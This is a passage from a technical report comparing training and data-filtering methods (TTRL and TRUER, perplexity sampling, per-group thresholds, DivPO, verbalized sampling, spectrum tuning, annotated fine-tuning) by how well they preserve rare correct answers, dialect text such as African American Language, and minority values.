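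The baselines are the untrained model, ordinary TTRL and training with the full answer key. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on 40 competition problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right.

| Training | One attempt | Majority of 32 | Any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| TTRL | 56.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| TRUER | 59.4% | 67.5% | 92.5% |
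| Full answer key | 64.6% | 77.5% | 92.5% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how often a right answer exists but loses the vote. TTRL narrowed the gap mostly by eliminating right answers. It raised single-attempt accuracy by 10 points, but the number of problems with at least one right answer fell from 36 to 31. For a different model on 370 MATH-500 problems, however, the share with at least one right answer rose from 89% to 93%.

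One MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest whole number at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, and a common mistake gives 3. The rectifier rejected 3 and chose the minority answer at three points in training, after which 24 of 32 solutions were right. With ordinary TTRL, all 32 gave 3. Shen and colleagues picked this case because the contrast was large. In another case, the rectifier rejected the popular wrong answer eight times, but a rule about ties kept it from choosing the right answer, which the model never learned.

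TRUER beat ordinary TTRL in all nine combinations of model, rectifier and test, by margins from under 1 point to more than 10. Recovering minority answers probably contributed little on MATH-500, where a version that only checked the leading answer scored within half a point of the full method. When the full method accepted a runner-up answer on that test, it was right 48 times and wrong 25 times.

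Part of the benefit comes from using a stronger model as the judge. In the table's example, the rectifier had 4 billion parameters and the model being trained had 1.7 billion. The same rectifier without its special training did almost as well, at 59.2%, although that training helped more on a harder test.

### Checks that do not depend on popularity

How much a better vote can help depends on how often the ordinary vote is wrong. After TTRL, the majority answer was right on 83% of the MATH-500 problems for the model that Shen and colleagues studied most closely, but for Qwen3-1.7B it was right on only 27% of a harder set. All these methods need answers that a program can compare. An essay or advice has no single final answer to count, so we can infer little from these results about how majority rewards would treat dissenting views.

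Votes are unnecessary when a developer can check an answer directly. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can test whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. It accepts a valid proof even if every other attempt failed. The developer still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

With a perfect check in the earlier example, the ten right solutions would have an advantage of +1.48 and the 22 wrong ones −0.67. If only one of the 32 were right, its advantage would be about +5.6, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. But training can reward a right answer only if the model produces it, so typicality can still prevent discovery even though it no longer affects the reward. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts, and one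 with a probability of 0.01% has only about a 0.3% chance.

He and colleagues present early evidence that rewards of this kind avoid the rise and fall they saw with a model's own votes and confidence, at least on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. They also describe rewards based on existing text, such as rewarding a model for correctly predicting the next words of a document. These rewards don't depend on agreement among the model's answers, but they do depend on what people have written, so popularity would again count against a correct claim that most documents contradict.

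## Selection methods that keep rare text and answers

A method that keeps rare material will also keep bad rare material unless something other than typicality separates the good from the bad. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but most text has no equivalent, so developers must combine partial checks of what is worth keeping with selection methods that make unusual text and answers more likely to be kept. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from stories and other creative tasks, with some from surveys of values and opinions and almost none from dialect.

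### Telling legitimate variety from noise

One way to check dialect text is to ask fluent speakers whether a speaker might say or write it. This catches the keyword lists and computer code that the detector misclassified in the studies of African American Language (AAL). Because people must be paid to read each page, the check can cover thousands of pages but not billions. Speakers also make mistakes, and a panel from one city or generation may reject usage from another.

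A factual claim needs a different check, such as a proof, a measurement or a source that others can inspect. This usually takes an expert's time, and it fails when a claim is correct but the evidence isn't available yet, which is a weakness of the COVID-19 fact-checking data. A separate "unverified" label would prevent such claims from being deleted as errors, though it would also preserve many that turn out to be wrong.

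A developer can check whether identifiable people hold an opinion and give reasons for it. Surveys and interviews can establish this, and the check rules out views that a model has made up to make an answer look balanced. But surveys miss people who can't be reached or who have good reason to keep quiet, and they don't help with a lone dissenter whose reasons are better than everyone else's. A view can also pass this check without being true, since people who think the Moon landings were faked can give reasons too.

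A page can be a good example of how people write even if its claims are false. For instance, a post in fluent AAL might recommend a fake cure. A developer could reasonably keep the post in the pretraining data, where a model might learn the dialect from it, but never reward an assistant for repeating the claim.

### Sampling across perplexity bands

The simplest change to a perplexity filter is to replace the cut-off with a sampling rate that falls gradually. De la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022), in *BERTIN*, did this to train a Spanish model cheaply. They had about 416 million web documents and wanted 50 million. Using a 5-gram model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia, they measured perplexity and then sampled most heavily from the middle of the range. Very low perplexity often meant short, repetitive text, and very high perplexity might mean poor quality. One of their two methods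 keeps a document W with probability

keep(W) = α · exp( −(1/β) · ((PPL(W) − m)/m)² )

where m is the median perplexity, α is the rate at the median, and β controls how quickly the rate falls on either side. If β is 1, for illustration, a page with twice the median perplexity is 37% as likely to survive as a median page, and one with three times the median is about 2% as likely.

The curve favors predictable pages over surprising ones more than it appears to. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so even the most predictable page keeps at least 37% of the median rate in this example, while the rate for surprising pages falls almost to zero. In Yang's matched questions, the AAL version typically had 1.65 times the perplexity of the mainstream one. An increase of that size from the median would cut a page's chance of being kept by about a third. That is much better than certain deletion, but a page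 that was already unusual for its subject would lose far more.

De la Rosa and colleagues compared this method with random sampling by training a model on each sample. After the first stage of training, the model trained on the middle-weighted sample was better at recognising names (87.8 against 86.4 out of 100) and slightly better at judging paraphrases and logical inference, but no better at labelling parts of speech. In a later stage, the random-sample model did much worse on some measures, but that comparison is unfair because the team had also changed a training setting for the other models.

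The resulting model favoured the Spanish of Spain. To fill the gap in "I have to ___ the bus", it ranked *coger* first, the normal verb in Spain but one that means "to have sex" in most of Latin America. De la Rosa and colleagues did not report the same test for the random sample, so the preference could come from the web pages themselves. They also warn that their samples may still contain too little colloquial writing, because the scores come from a model trained on Wikipedia.

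### A separate threshold for each group

Developers can also judge each page against others of its own kind. *FineWeb2* does this by language and the Dolma 3 pipeline does it by topic, and a developer could do the same by dialect or source.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 pages in a standard variety (80,000 good and 20,000 noise) and 1,000 pages in a dialect (600 good and 400 noise). A perplexity cut-off of 300 keeps 90% of the good standard pages and 20% of the standard noise, but only 25% of the good dialect pages and 10% of the dialect noise. A cut-off of 500 keeps 98% of the good standard pages and 60% of the standard noise, along with 80% of the good dialect pages and 30% of the dialect noise. The table shows how many pages each rule keeps.

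| Cut-off | Standard, good | Standard, noise | Dialect, good | Dialect, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 for all pages | 72,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 40 |
| 500 for all pages | 78,400 | 12,000 | 480 | 120 |
| 300 for standard, 500 for dialect | 72,000 | 4,000 | 480 | 120 |

In an invented example, raising the perplexity cut-off for all pages keeps 330 more good dialect pages but also lets in 8,080 more pages of noise. If the cut-off is raised only for the dialect, the same 330 pages are kept with only 80 more pages of noise. The reduction in noise should be large whenever a group is small and its good pages have unusually high perplexity.

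However, a program has to sort the pages by variety first. Suppose it finds every dialect page but also labels 400 pages of standard-variety noise as dialect. At the looser cut-off, 240 of those pages pass, and noise rises from 20% to 43% of the text labelled as dialect. The overall corpus is hardly worse, but the model learns an inaccurate version of the dialect. This could easily happen with a detector as unreliable as the one used for AAL.

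Keeping the same share of every group avoids choosing thresholds but assumes that the groups are equally clean. In the example, the strict cut-off keeps 76% of the standard pages. Keeping 76% of the dialect pages would keep 760, but only 600 are good.

Separate thresholds are easiest to apply when something other than the writing identifies the group. For instance, many Mexican and Argentine sites have national web addresses, so a Spanish filter could set a threshold for each country without a dialect detector. AAL has no such marker. The effect of separate thresholds on a trained model is unknown because the studies of AAL and Spanish did not try them.

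### Added collections and audits

Changing a filter's threshold can't recover text that the web doesn't contain, but developers can add collections chosen with speakers of the dialect, who can say which texts are authentic, which are caricatures and which their communities would not want a model to imitate. Collecting enough text is difficult. Making a dialect 1% of a trillion-token corpus takes 10 billion tokens, or roughly 7.5 billion words, which is more than 800,000 hours of conversation at 150 words a minute.

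A few hundred hours could still provide a test of whether a model understands the dialect, or examples of good text for a quality classifier. A developer would have to over-represent the dialect in the classifier's examples, because matching its share of the web may not protect it.

An audit of deleted pages is cheaper than either. If 0.1% of the deleted pages are in a dialect, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one dialect page, so the auditor should draw most of the sample from pages that a detector flags and some from the rest. If three speakers each spend two minutes on each of 400 flagged pages, the reading takes 40 hours and costs $2,000 at $50 an hour. The result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, enough to reveal a serious loss. The audit would mostly miss dialect pages that the detector failed to flag. Running it before training also leaves time to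 change the filter.

### Comparisons among deliberately different answers

Preference training also has a shortage of rare material, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, the comparisons can't reveal this difference.

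They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four answers to each. One answer was a model's usual reply, one was balanced, and two leaned in opposite directions on a scale of values. The main scales come from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression.

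People's choices varied widely in every country, while 21 language models answering in English leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. This figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where a person chose the model's usual reply.

When the researchers sampled four answers independently from one model, the set included a traditional answer in 15% of cases and a survival-oriented one in 30%, averaged over the models. When they instead asked the models to write four responses representing diverse values, without naming the values, the figures rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Raising the temperature did not reliably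 have this effect. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent samples include one about 15% of the time, and it would take 23 samples to reach 60%.

Variety among the answers greatly affected what models could learn. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models to favour one set of values at a time, using comparisons labelled by a GPT-4o judge. When the answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When a single model produced deliberately different answers, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, the experiment shows that the data contained a signal a model could learn, but not that people liked what it learned. A model that consistently favours traditional values isn't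 pluralistic, but a developer who can't teach a model those values has no way to serve people who hold them.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. Researchers can use these explanations to check whether an annotator had reasons for a minority choice or made a mistake. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset about values, used Community Alignment as a baseline but kept only the prompts that annotators had written themselves, because the others might not raise questions of values.

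Community Alignment also preserves disagreement, because 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators each. In two earlier datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, each prompt had one annotator, so nobody could tell a divided population from one person's odd taste. With ten annotators, a developer can record a six-to-four split instead of a win for the majority, and methods such as preference matching could use that split as a target. Ten people are still too few to detect small minorities reliably, since a random panel of ten will miss a view held by 10% of people about 35% of the time.

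Some common methods treat disagreement as error. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes combining several model judges to average out individual noise. Averaging makes sense for a mathematics answer and for the quirks of model judges, which don't represent any group of people. But averaging human votes on a contested question loses information about who disagrees and how strongly.

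### Rare but good answers as positive examples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers a model learns from. In ordinary direct preference optimisation, the answer with the highest reward serves as the good example and the one with the lowest as the bad example. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
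2. Answers close enough to the top score form a good group, and those close enough to the bottom form a bad group.
3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the positive example, and the most common one in the bad group becomes the negative example.

If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, any answer scoring at least 7 can be the positive example. A rare answer scoring 7.5 is then chosen over a common one scoring 9.5. The researchers measured an answer's rarity by the model's own probability, by how often its words appeared in other answers, or by asking another model.

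In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before further training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Ordinary preference training, using new answers generated during training, cut the average share of unique details from 24% to 9%, while the best version of DivPO raised it to 54%. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between the two methods in percentage points.

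The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over ordinary preference training, comes from a task in which the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The reward model scored DivPO's lists 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model wrote full stories from the lists, the stories at the same threshold contained only 15% more distinct words and scored 2% lower.

DivPO protects a rare answer only if the reward model gives it a high score. In the example above, a good answer in AAL that scores 6.5 because of its dialect would not qualify, however rare it was. The reward model may also give some rare answers high scores by mistake, which would matter more for medical advice than for names. The minority-preserving reward used in mathematics carries a similar risk. DivPO also has no target for how common an answer should be, so it could make an unusual opinion more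 common in a model's answers than it is among people.

### Asking for several answers

Users of a finished model can recover some variety without any training. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. The reasoning is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but a typical response to a request for a distribution should contain several different jokes. Users can also ask for answers below a chosen probability to get more unusual ones.

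In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. Human raters' scores rose by 25.7%, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The researchers ask the model for a few answers at a time, because quality falls when it writes too many.

The probabilities themselves seem to add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compared the method with asking a model to list every answer it could think of. Its measure adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended questions, Llama 8B scored 10.0% with the plain list and 9.2% when it also gave probabilities, while GPT-4o scored 11.0% and 8.7%. The original verbalized-sampling prompt scored slightly lower still, at 9.1% and 7.3%. On simple questions with a fixed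 set of answers, giving probabilities raised Llama's score by about one point and lowered GPT-4o's by more than five.

The comparison is worth repeating with current systems, because GPT-4o and Llama 8B are old models and *Verbalized Sampling* reports larger benefits for more capable ones. For now, a plain request for a list is the better default. However, Liu and colleagues found that answers became shorter and worse further down the list, so a rare answer near the end may be rare because it is poor.

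They also found that different models gave the best sets of answers to different questions. Across 18 open models, the best single model scored 23.8% on requests taken from real conversations, while choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have scored 33.0%. Using a program trained to predict the best model for each question scored 26.3%. The best single model overall was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. It gave many distinct answers of modest quality, which score well on this measure.

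### Training on many valid answers

*Spectrum Tuning* describes a way to train models to give a range of answers when a question has more than one. Its training data covers more than 90 tasks, such as predicting how a particular person answers a survey or drawing numbers at random. Each example contains a task description and many possible outputs in random order. The base model learns to predict only the outputs. Before any outputs appear, it has to spread its probabilities over everything the description allows. As more appear, it can adjust to the particular person or pattern.

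The researchers tested three models on seven datasets not used in training. Spectrum tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model in ten of the 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. The table shows the divergence between the model's distribution and people's for two opinion datasets, where zero means an exact match.

| Dataset and model | Base model | Standard later training | Spectrum tuning |
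|---|---|---|---|
| Global opinion surveys: Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Global opinion surveys: Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Global opinion surveys: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Opinions in the Habermas dataset: Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Opinions in the Habermas dataset: Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Opinions in the Habermas dataset: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

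Spectrum tuning does better than standard training mostly because it avoids damaging the base models, which were already nearly as close to people's opinions as the spectrum-tuned models. But the spectrum-tuned models are easier to use, because they put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, while base models often put only about half there.

Models tuned with this method generally did worse than standard assistants on ordinary benchmarks and often ignored instructions such as "in five words", so it is a poor replacement for an assistant's normal training. It is better suited to training a separate model to simulate surveys or predict preferences.

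### Annotated training data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to keep the variety of pretraining inside an ordinary assistant. They treat writing an answer as two steps, choosing what it will be about and then putting it into words:

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x,z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and z is a plan, such as a story's topic, location and characters. R is the probability of each plan, Q is the probability of the wording given the plan, and the sum is over all plans. Fine-tuning on example answers usually changes both R and Q, so a model that learns from a narrow set of stories picks up their plots as well as their polished wording.

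To separate choosing a plan from carrying it out, the researchers had another model write short tags describing each passage of the pretraining text, and put them before the passage. In fine-tuning, each example answer also had tags, but the model learned only from the answer. It therefore learned how to carry out a plan while mostly keeping its earlier range of plans. In use, the model writes tags first and then an answer that matches them.

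Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had a diversity score of 8.56. Standard fine-tuning cut this to 6.88, while the annotated version scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on nine ordinary benchmarks was almost the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. Skipping the tags when generating a story lowered the diversity score to 7.01. Adding tags only during fine-tuning also gave much weaker results, so developers can't easily apply the method to an already pretrained model.

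The tags describe content such as topic and place, not dialect or point of view. A developer could add tags for those, but the method would then preserve their shares in the pretraining data. If filtering had left AAL at 0.01% of the corpus, the model would rarely plan to use AAL unless a prompt called for it. Springer and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on example answers, so later preference training might still narrow the range of plans.

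### Variety in jokes, dialect and belief

Song's survey groups verbalized sampling, spectrum tuning and DivPO under "creative exploration", and most tests of these methods have used creative tasks. A model that tells many different coffee jokes may still tell them all in mainstream American English and from much the same outlook. The table shows how far the tests cover dialect and differences of opinion.

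| Method | Main tests | Dialect | Opinions or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity bands | Standard Spanish language tasks | A few sentences, with no comparison of sampling methods | No |
| Separate thresholds | Whole languages | No | No |
| Deliberately different answers | Everyday requests in five countries | No | Yes, broad values |
| DivPO | Invented people, word lists and stories | No | No |
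| Verbalized sampling | Creative writing, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions | No | No |
| Spectrum tuning | Surveys, reviews, random draws and other tasks | No | Yes, survey answers |
| Annotated training data | Stories and open-ended chat | No | No |

Even the tests on opinions concern disagreements common enough to show up in surveys. They provide little evidence about a view held by one person in a thousand or a correct claim that most experts reject.

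Changing the prompt would not be enough to extend the methods to dialect. A model asked for four answers in different dialects would probably produce some caricatures, and raters would then have to choose between a good answer in mainstream English and a bad imitation of their own speech. Answers written by speakers of those dialects would avoid this but cost much more.

### Stereotypes, falsehoods and private speech

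Keeping more rare text can do harm. Deas and colleagues found that annotators judged more of the AAL text in C4 stereotyped or offensive when the blocklist was not applied. A looser filter therefore works best with a separate check for abuse, made by people who know the dialect. An ordinary toxicity detector may not be enough, because it can misclassify the dialect as abuse.

Falsehoods are easier to handle, because developers can later train a model not to repeat misconceptions in its training data. Methods that favour unusual answers should not apply in the same way to settled questions of fact, where the rarest answer is usually wrong. On open questions, an assistant can mention the unusual claim and the evidence for it.

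Private speech is harder to use because the most authentic examples of a dialect are often conversations among people who never expected outsiders to read them. A fluent speaker could confirm that a family's messages are genuine, but a developer would still need permission to use them. Removing names may also protect people less in a small community, where a few details can identify someone. Recordings made with the speakers' consent avoid the problem, but they are slow to collect, and people who know they are being recorded may speak more formally than they do at home.
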